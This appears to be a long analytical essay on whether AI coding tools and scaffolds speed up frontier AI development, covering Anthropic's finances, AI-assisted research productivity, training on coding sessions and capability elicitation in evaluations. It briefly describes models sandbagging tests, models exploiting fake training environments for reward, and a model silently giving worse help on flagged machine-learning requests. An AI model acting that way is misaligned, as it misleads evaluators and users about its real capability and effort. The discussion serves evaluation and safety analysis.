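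Press accounts are vague about how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* attributes "much" of the revenue to coding, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work.

Estimates of Claude Code's revenue are annualised, which usually means the latest month's revenue is multiplied by twelve. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic made the tool widely available, The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) put the figure at more than $200 million. By that December it had passed $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). That was about 12% of Anthropic's total revenue in the last quarter of 2025, annualised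 in the same way. Coding as a whole must account for a larger share, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) warns that the company's revenue base will narrow if business demand for coding levels off.

OpenAI has so far filed for a share sale only confidentially, so there are no comparable accounts for Codex. Cursor is one of the leaders in the market Cale thought of entering. Within months of his question, its annualised revenue had grown to ten times its November 2024 level, and The Decoder reported it at $500 million in June 2025.

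Claude Code raised investors' expectations long before it earned much. In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion. By the end of July, the company was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, and The Decoder credited much of its momentum to Claude Code. Claude Code's $200 million in annual revenue couldn't justify an extra $112 billion by itself, so investors seem to have taken it as a sign of how much businesses would eventually pay for agents. A first successful product can raise expectations this way, but investors would learn little from another coding tool in 2026.

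Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second, and this slowdown offers some evidence about whether better models or better tools drive sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors'. He writes that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation.

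The two explanations have opposite implications for the profit argument. If customers left or held back because a competitor had a better model, then a better model is worth a great deal to its developer, and tools that bring in more customers make it worth even more. If most people who want a coding agent already have one, a stronger model or a new tool will bring in less new revenue. One quarter of data isn't enough to decide between them, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage drops in the summer.

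### A company's own tool and an outside tool

Money spent on Claude Code goes to Anthropic, while the maker of an outside tool passes on some of what it earns to whichever company supplies the model. If the maker buys access to the model through a cloud platform, the platform takes a share too. Business Standard reports that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

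Outside tools might contribute less for this reason, and they might be a poor argument for more investment in AI if they lose money. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported, citing people familiar with the figures, that Cursor's gross margins were negative in 2025, meaning that the service cost more to provide than customers paid for it. The worst losses came from individual subscribers who used the tool heavily for a fixed fee, while Cursor paid Anthropic for the compute they used.

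For the model's maker, though, such a customer is better than a profitable one, because Cursor passed on its users' payments and added some of its investors' money. Thin margins at a tool company are therefore weak evidence against the profit argument, at least while investors are willing to cover the losses. Dotan put Cursor's cash reserves at about $1 billion. He also reported that its contracts with businesses, which charge partly by use, had much better margins, so the tool could survive without the subsidy.

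Outside tools also affect competition between the companies that train models. Cursor offered GPT-5 to its users on the day OpenAI released it. Users of such tools can switch models without learning a new program, so a company that falls behind can lose customers quickly. That gives each company a stronger reason to train the best model, even if the tool doesn't increase total sales. In the formula, the effect is closer to a rise in a than in s.

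A company's own tool can weaken this pressure. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. A business that has built its work around Claude Code may stay while a competitor's model is temporarily better. Anthropic then has somewhat less reason to hurry, although the revenue from those customers also gives it more to spend. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

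A tool that runs an open model on its user's own computers earns the model's developer nothing. If it attracts people who would otherwise have paid for Claude or GPT, it reduces Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue. A builder who accepts the profit argument could therefore support only open models that users run themselves, though popularity may still help those models' developers raise money. This choice also does not address the other ways a scaffold can increase danger.

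### Whether money is what limits training

Anthropic hasn't been short of cash. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion by the time of the filing and still had $131 billion, and he concludes that it has spent very little. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that it earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, which is close to its revenue in the first half of 2025. The share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), which is more than twice what customers had paid the company in the first nine months of the year.

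If a developer has this much unspent money, a few million dollars more from a coding tool won't let it train anything it couldn't have trained anyway. For the recent past, this objection largely refutes the claim that tool revenue pays for training, but it doesn't refute the claim about expectations, because investors supplied the money in the hope of future sales. At the offering price, they valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

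The objection is also weaker for the coming years. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's cash at the end of June and the proceeds of the share sale together cover less than a quarter of these commitments. Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue will have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that meeting its commitments depends on growing revenue.

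Some of the plans can still change. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could give up this capacity if demand from coding tools disappoints, but strong demand would give it a reason to keep the chips, which it can also use for training. Most of its other large contracts are harder to leave, and some require payment even for unused capacity.

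The supply of chips and power also limits training. Anthropic says in the filing that customers want more compute than it has, and that it treats its compute as a single pool for all purposes. In the short run, new customers may therefore take chips away from training, and a successful new coding tool could even slow work on the next model for a few months. While compute is short, a scaffold that uses fewer tokens needn't reduce Anthropic's revenue, because the company can sell the freed compute to other customers or use it for research.

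Anthropic responded to the shortage in the third quarter by buying more capacity. According to Asianet Newsable, it obtained $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long contracts and were a main cause of its operating loss. It also placed large orders for later years. Its minimum purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, as revenue grew rapidly. This fits the profit argument, except that the chips arrive a year or more after the revenue.

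When one company buys more chips, the total supply available for AI grows by less than the size of its order. While factories and power stations can't expand quickly, Anthropic's purchases leave fewer chips for competitors, and the added demand mostly raises prices. Higher prices then encourage manufacturers to build more, so tool revenue should affect total training less in the next year than over the next five.

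Sometimes neither money nor chips is the limit. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Amodei also promised, on the day the shares began trading, that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". While such a delay lasts, extra revenue from tools can't shorten it unless commercial pressure leads the company to break its promise, or the money helps to solve the security problem. (AI companies also argue that revenue pays for their safety research.)

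Perhaps Anthropic would spend nearly as much on training even if coding tools earned far less. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems develop their own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its potential market as all knowledge work, worth $40 trillion a year. Today's income from coding is minor by comparison. But it is the main evidence so far that customers will pay for agents at all, and without it investors might have been less willing to finance the larger plan.

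### What one more tool adds

Even if the profit argument is right about coding tools in general, a single builder is responsible only for the difference their own tool makes, and that difference varies greatly from tool to tool. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that two customers, which Anthropic didn't name, supplied about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If one of them is a coding company, its decisions could noticeably affect what Anthropic expects to earn.

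Most builders are much smaller than that. According to PYMNTS, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each spend at least $100,000 a year, and together they paid about $12 billion in the first half of 2026. That is an average of roughly $1 million each, or $2 million a year. If a new tool's maker grew to spend that average amount, and none of the tool's users would otherwise have paid for Claude, Anthropic would gain about $2 million a year in revenue. At 8 to 57 cents of training spending per dollar of revenue, its training budget would rise by between $160,000 and $1.1 million a year. That is at most about 0.01% of the roughly $12 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute for training, research and internal use.

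Even this estimate is too high for a competitor to Cursor or Claude Code, because of its assumption about users. Most programmers who would try such a tool already use another one, often with the same models. If nine out of ten of them would have bought the same tokens anyway, the increase falls to a tenth of the figure above. A tool that brings agents to a profession that has hardly used them would add more revenue per user, because few of its customers would be switching from another tool.

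The estimate could also be too low for a builder whose ideas spread. OpenAI copied features from Claude Code into Codex within months, and a feature that slightly improves every coding tool affects much more revenue than the inventor's own sales bring in. If an idea raised s by 0.1% for all of Anthropic's customers, the training budget would rise by 0.11% to 0.16% under the formula, or roughly $13 million to $19 million a year. The inventor would be responsible for that increase only until someone else would have had the same idea.

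## Tools that speed up AI research itself

A coding tool can lead to stronger models sooner even if it earns the models' developers no money. Building a model takes a lot of ordinary programming, so a tool that helps programmers also helps the people who build models. Developers can also train new models on coding sessions, and those models may learn to do on their own what earlier models needed a scaffold to do.

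### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest account of AI use inside an AI company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

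The timing suggests that scaffolds contributed to the increase. Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to copy. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Scaffolds are what let models run code, but the models also improved during 2025, so Claude Code can't explain the whole increase.

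Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The company also asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was lower and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

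Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so the estimate overstates how much time Claude saved.

In September, Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The index is a poor measure of research speed because it would rise even if Claude took as long as a person to do the tasks it led. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%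 of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems rate AI-generated work.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

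### More code without equally more progress

The most detailed long-term study of how coding tools affect output, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at an ordinary company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code.) Developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

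Part of that rise may have had other causes, so he and his colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. They think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

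Earlier results varied even more. In the randomised trials that He and colleagues cite, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. In METR's field study, AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower.

The added pull requests at the software company were larger than before, and developers didn't undo them more often, so people probably didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues didn't measure what the extra code accomplished. They found that checking it fell to people who were already busy. The load per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Anthropic also says human review has become a bottleneck in its own work.

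AI companies may gain more than this firm did. Developers there submitted 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could have been due to chance. Anthropic, for example, started in 2021, so most of its code must be fairly new.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, asked three AI models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, core contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on about 1% of their working days in the second half of 2025 and on 8% in the second quarter of 2026. The estimates are rough, and for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or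 built something different. Codex is a scaffold, so the result is better evidence of how quickly OpenAI can improve its coding tool than of how quickly it can train a model.

AI may be used less widely elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI and found traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. AI often leaves no trace, so the real share is probably higher. Pull requests with these traces were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8 percentage points, although the gap disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor. Over time, human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request. If that continues, people will understand less of the code behind AI systems, which could increase the danger even if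 no model arrives sooner.

### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic explains its bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says how much a whole process gains when only one part of it gets faster. If coding takes up a share c of a project's time and a tool makes coding s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a research project and the rest goes to choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.54 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. An eightfold gain in coding would make the whole project four times as fast, as Anthropic's employees estimated, only if coding took 86% of the time. Either the estimate is too high or Claude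 helps with much more than coding, and probably both are true.

By the same formula, another coding tool matters less to researchers who already have a good one. A tool that speeds up coding by 10% makes the project in this example 3.8% faster for a team that still writes everything by hand, but only 0.7% faster for a team whose coding is already eight times as fast. If every AI researcher got that 0.7% speedup for a year, and progress depended only on how fast they worked, the next models would arrive about two and a half days sooner. If one researcher in a hundred got it, they would arrive less than an hour sooner.

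These numbers are illustrative and could be too high or too low. When coding gets faster, researchers can turn to projects that need more of it, as Anthropic did with its 800 fixes. Coding then makes up more of the work, so better tools matter more than the formula suggests. But experiments also need chips, and a team that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from programming them sooner. Anthropic says its employees already have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

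Safety researchers also use these tools, perhaps more than their colleagues do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, but about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, and one week isn't much data. Still, a better agent may speed up Anthropic's safety research more than its other research. It can't speed up legislation in the same way. Anthropic gives the example that more intelligence can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. If safety research and model development both became twice as fast, governments would still have half as long to respond.

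### How a coding session trains a model

When the commenter on LessWrong worried about a model whose training included using perfect software, Cale replied that his scaffold wouldn't train the model. Most similar tools in 2024 didn't train models either, but Cursor has since started developing its own. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks explained how they made Composer 2, Cursor's coding model.

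Training started from Kimi 2.5, a large open model. In the first stage, the model only learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of code. This taught it about programming libraries and common patterns, but it still couldn't reliably tell correct code from incorrect code.

Reinforcement learning came next. Cursor sets up an environment that resembles a user's computer as closely as possible and gives the model a task there. The model works inside Cursor's own scaffold, with the same tools it would use for a customer. A session may run to about 50 turns and take five or ten minutes. The result then gets a score, or reward, which might come from an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles, or from another model that judges the work. The training software uses the score to adjust the model's parameters. Every five to fifteen minutes it produces a new version of the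 model, which attempts more tasks.

A common form of this training has the model try the same task several times and compares the rewards. If session i earns a reward of rᵢ and the average is r̄, training makes the choices in that session more likely in proportion to rᵢ − r̄. Suppose two of four sessions pass the tests and earn 1, while the other two fail and earn 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the choices in the successful sessions more likely and those in the failed sessions less likely, without anyone having to work out which of the 50 steps made the difference.

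Composer trained in simulations, but real use of a tool helps its maker design them by showing what people ask for, what their projects look like and where agents fail. Cassano agreed with the interviewer that Cursor's position gives it unusual access to coding data. He also said models sometimes recognise a fake environment and learn tricks that earn rewards only there, which makes knowledge of real environments more valuable.

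A company could use a model's judgements of real coding sessions directly as training rewards. Anthropic already has a Claude model judge whether Claude Code sessions succeeded without the user having to correct the agent, and it published the results as evidence of progress.

Cassano says that Composer costs about a tenth as much as Claude Opus because Cursor trained it only for software engineering inside Cursor. He has a product to promote, but a specialised model could well be much cheaper to run. A model this narrow needn't advance AI in general. Still, Cursor's popularity led to another company training models, and Cassano hopes that later versions of Composer won't rely on someone else's open model.

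Builders have more control over this route than over most others. A builder who doesn't train models can decline to sell session records and can choose a model supplier whose terms prohibit training on customer data. The choice of supplier matters because a scaffold like Codex sends the supplier the whole session history on every pass.

### What the next model learns from the scaffold

Cale planned to give his tool instructions on writing good tests. Suppose such a tool tells a model to write a test before it changes any code, and this makes the model succeed more often. If a developer trains on those sessions, the training reinforces whatever the model did in the successful ones, including writing the test first. A later model may do this without being told, and the toolmaker can delete the instruction. Cassano describes something similar at Cursor, which still gives Composer a prompt. He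 thinks the model would know what to do without one, because training has taught it the best way to use Cursor's tools.

A better scaffold can also make tasks usable for training that were previously too hard. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. With 16 independent attempts per task and a 1% chance of success on each, the model can learn from only 15% of tasks, because every attempt fails on the rest. If a better scaffold raises the chance of success to 5%, that share rises to 56%. A scaffold that still fails 19 times out of 20 could therefore be very useful to a company training a model, even if it looks nearly useless to customers.

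This may be one reason good scaffolds now perform so similarly on bug reports. Hu and colleagues suspected that models had learned to do what the scaffold does by training on similar tasks, and Cassano's account shows how that could happen.

An outside builder's trick can therefore outlast the tool that introduced it, but the builder makes less difference than this suggests. End-to-end reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so a model that sometimes writes tests by chance will learn to write them more often even without a scaffold. The trick matters most when models would rarely have produced it without the builder's tool.

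Training a model inside its maker's scaffold also puts outside developers at a disadvantage, because their tools have to compete with a scaffold the model used throughout its training. Cursor, for example, wants all of Composer's capacity to serve work inside Cursor. As more companies train this way, outside tools should be less likely to add capability, and so less likely to speed up AI progress or reveal anything.

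### A tool that refuses machine-learning work

As a compromise, Cale suggested that he could forbid customers from using his tool for machine-learning engineering and add simple technical measures to make it very bad at that work. He noted that the code would have to be closed, since anyone with the source could remove the measures.

Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. In the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure or chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it pointed out that a technical limit also works on people willing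 to break the terms. Like those terms, a clause in Cale's contract would mostly stop careful customers.

At first, Fable gave worse help on flagged requests without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11, two days after the card was published. Flagged requests now go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

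The protest was partly about secrecy and partly about where to draw the line between frontier model development and other AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that this line is extremely blurry, if it exists at all. Much safety research involves training models or studying their internals, and the essay's author knew almost no safety researchers who could tell whether their own work would trigger the limit. Ordinary engineering overlaps with AI development too. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the debugging setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It did so by reading logs and testing one setting at a time, which any good coding tool needs to be able to do.

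Even an accurate filter would mostly flag harmless requests, because so few requests concern frontier development. Suppose 3 in 10,000 do, and a filter flags all of them along with 1 in 1,000 of the others. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 13, and about 10 of those would be harmless.

Cale's version would also be weaker than Anthropic's because Anthropic controls the model, so its limit applies in every scaffold that uses Fable. A customer whom Cale's tool turned away could use the same model through Claude Code or a command line. Keeping the code closed wouldn't prevent this, though it would make the restriction harder to remove. The restriction would withhold only whatever advantage Cale's tool had over the alternatives, which would be nothing if an AI laboratory already had a comparable tool. Cale's tool would still bring in revenue for model developers, and they could still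 copy its ideas. Cale would lose little business by adding the restriction, since few of his customers would be training frontier models, but it would probably achieve little.

A restriction on customers also leaves the model's maker free to use it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of them are commercial. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research while everyone else has access (Fortune, 2026). He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but that holds only until a competitor uses the model to overtake its maker. Howard does have a point that Anthropic gains most from the present arrangement, because it has both the unrestricted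 model and the chips to put its results to use. Whether this arrangement makes the world safer depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than the competitors it holds back.

### Tools built to automate AI research

Some companies sell what Cale wanted to leave out. The startup Intology makes Locus, a scaffold that turns language models into AI researchers. In *Import AI 468*, Clark reports Locus's results on PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve an open model. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% without a special scaffold and 44.7% with Locus. The human baseline is 51.1%. Intology says the benchmark's developers verified the results and checked for cheating.

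The gain of 10.6 points is almost as large as the difference between Opus 5 without Locus and Claude Opus 4.6, which led the benchmark in March 2026 with 23.2%. On a variant of the test that allows much more computing time, Locus reached 51.6%, compared with 44.3% for Opus 4.8. Clark, who also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, concludes that current models could do far more AI research than people are getting out of them.

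PostTrainBench covers one stage of development on small models, so a high score doesn't mean that Locus could improve a model like Opus 5. Locus's customers aren't necessarily frontier laboratories. Intology says that Locus trained a language model for Bubble, whose product lets people build apps without writing code, and that the new model is faster and much cheaper to run.

Even so, Locus affects AI progress much more directly than another code editor does. A general coding tool speeds up a part of research that is already fast at the leading companies. Locus also designs and runs the experiments, where, by Amdahl's law, further speedups now help most. Its makers can't argue, as Cale did, that their product has almost no effect on skill at machine-learning research, because they are selling that skill.

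## How better tools help to measure hidden capability

The Locus result also supports building better tools, because anyone who had tested Claude Opus 5 on PostTrainBench without a special scaffold would have underestimated how well it can do AI research.

Errors like this matter because AI companies choose safeguards based on test results. Suppose a company tests a new model in a weak scaffold, finds it below a capability threshold, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. Months later, an outside developer publishes a better scaffold, and users can do what the extra safeguards were supposed to prevent. If the better scaffold had come out before the test and the company had used it, the company would have known to add the extra safeguards before release. On this argument, people who build good scaffolds make AI safer even if they only want to sell them.

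Whether better tools arrive before or after a model's release matters most for open models. Anthropic can retest Claude and restrict it at any time, but nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. METR (2024) suggested that testers add a safety margin to their results, partly because of a similar worry that reckless or malicious people might steal a model and then improve it.

### Where the gap comes from

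The size of the elicitation gap depends on which methods a test's result is compared with. For a decision about safeguards, the comparison should be with the best methods that a likely attacker could use before the next test. A method that nobody will invent for ten years doesn't make today's release more dangerous.

Of the causes of hidden capability, toolmakers can do the most about a poor scaffold. The model may lack a tool it needs, or its answers may not reach the grader, as happened to most of OpenClaw's bug fixes with the minimal adapter. A better scaffold fixes these problems directly.

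Tests also limit how much computing a model may use on a task, usually by capping tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens grow roughly in proportion to tᵇ, where t is the human time and b is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

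A tester can raise the token cap, but a tool that wastes fewer tokens also helps. If a scaffold needed only a quarter of the tokens for every task, the same budget would cover tasks four to seven times as long.

Sometimes the model has never trained on anything like the task. Its developer can then train it further, and so can anyone with a copy of an open model. A toolmaker can only add instructions and examples to the prompt, which is a weak substitute for training.

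Last, the model may recognise the test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A better scaffold doesn't help, because the model can underperform in it too. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found no signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, though it called its evidence weak. Further training might bring out abilities that a model is withholding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, listed whether this works reliably as an open question in a call for research proposals.

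### What safety frameworks ask of testers

Anthropic has found it hard to turn elicitation into a rule. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the early policy specified using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold. Anthropic dropped both methods in October 2024 because it had concluded that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. From then on, testers were to match the effort that Anthropic expected from potential adversaries.

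Anthropic also admitted that month that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, according to its log of updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to fully retest a model once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The policy used elapsed time because Anthropic had no way to measure the improvements themselves. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold.

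The 2026 policy prescribes no method of elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk and to publish what it finds. The threshold for AI systems that automate AI research also now depends less on test scores. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. No coding benchmark can establish whether either condition is met. The work Anthropic's own staff get done with Claude Code is better evidence, but a better version of Claude Code could also help to push the company over the threshold.

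Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. GovAI worried that some of them would use Anthropic's rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own.

Outside testers depend partly on developers to find out what a model can do. Before METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. A single score in a single scaffold gives only a lower bound on what an agent can do. Open Philanthropy wanted evaluations to establish reliable upper bounds for a given budget, and it asked applicants to document the scaffold behind every result.

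### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR reports a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in two scaffolds of its own. People who use Claude Code and Codex every day have often suspected that METR's scaffolds are worse than these commercial products and that its figures are therefore too low. METR published a direct comparison in February 2026.

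METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In its other scaffold, Triframe, an advisor first suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex runs a simple loop like ReAct's but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a loop, but it can start helpers to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, and each company has tuned its product for its own models.

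METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, each in whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed better for it. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same kinds of task. In every scaffold, Opus 4.5 could use 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 could use 16 million. METR made small changes so that the agents knew how many tokens they had left and could retry failed requests. It also looked for cheating and read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse. It rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of a stray space or line break.

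To compare two scaffolds, METR drew many random samples from the results (a *bootstrap*), calculated both time horizons for each sample and counted how often the commercial scaffold was ahead. Two equally good scaffolds would each be ahead about half the time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

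The transcripts suggest why the work put into these products did not improve their results. Their makers designed them for users who check on the agent from time to time, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In some runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

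METR reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens to check whether it had needed more, and the time horizon barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit the Codex scaffold better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. METR also thought its integration with Claude Code and Codex was still rough, and that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve their performance.

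Earlier checks had given similar results. METR had seen no major improvement from Claude Code with two older Claude models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold and, by a rough estimate, less than an hour in the Codex scaffold. That comparison was imperfect because METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI made this test possible by releasing their scaffolds. Without them, METR would have had little evidence that its own scaffolds were good enough, and no way to prove its critics wrong. However, the released scaffolds revealed no hidden capability in these models. If METR had relied on Codex alone, it would have underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

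The result is weaker evidence about newer models. Hu and colleagues found that recent models gained more from an elaborate scaffold on long, unfamiliar tasks. METR expects to repeat its comparison as new models come out.

### Where more inference changed the answer

The best evidence of hidden capability comes from tests that gave models more tokens with little change to the scaffold. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual for simulated hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

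In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could put it past a capability threshold. AISI doesn't report that any company reclassified a model because of AISI's results.

One of AISI's tests shows how a low token cap can lead to a false conclusion. *The Last Ones* is a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At least one model completed it, but none did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly reported that no current model could complete it. In an earlier comparison of seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. An attacker would need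 money to raise the budget this way, but no special skill.

Larger budgets also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures cyber time horizons at a success rate of 80%. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the small budget, so the shortage of hard tasks limits the measurement of their capability more than the token budget does.

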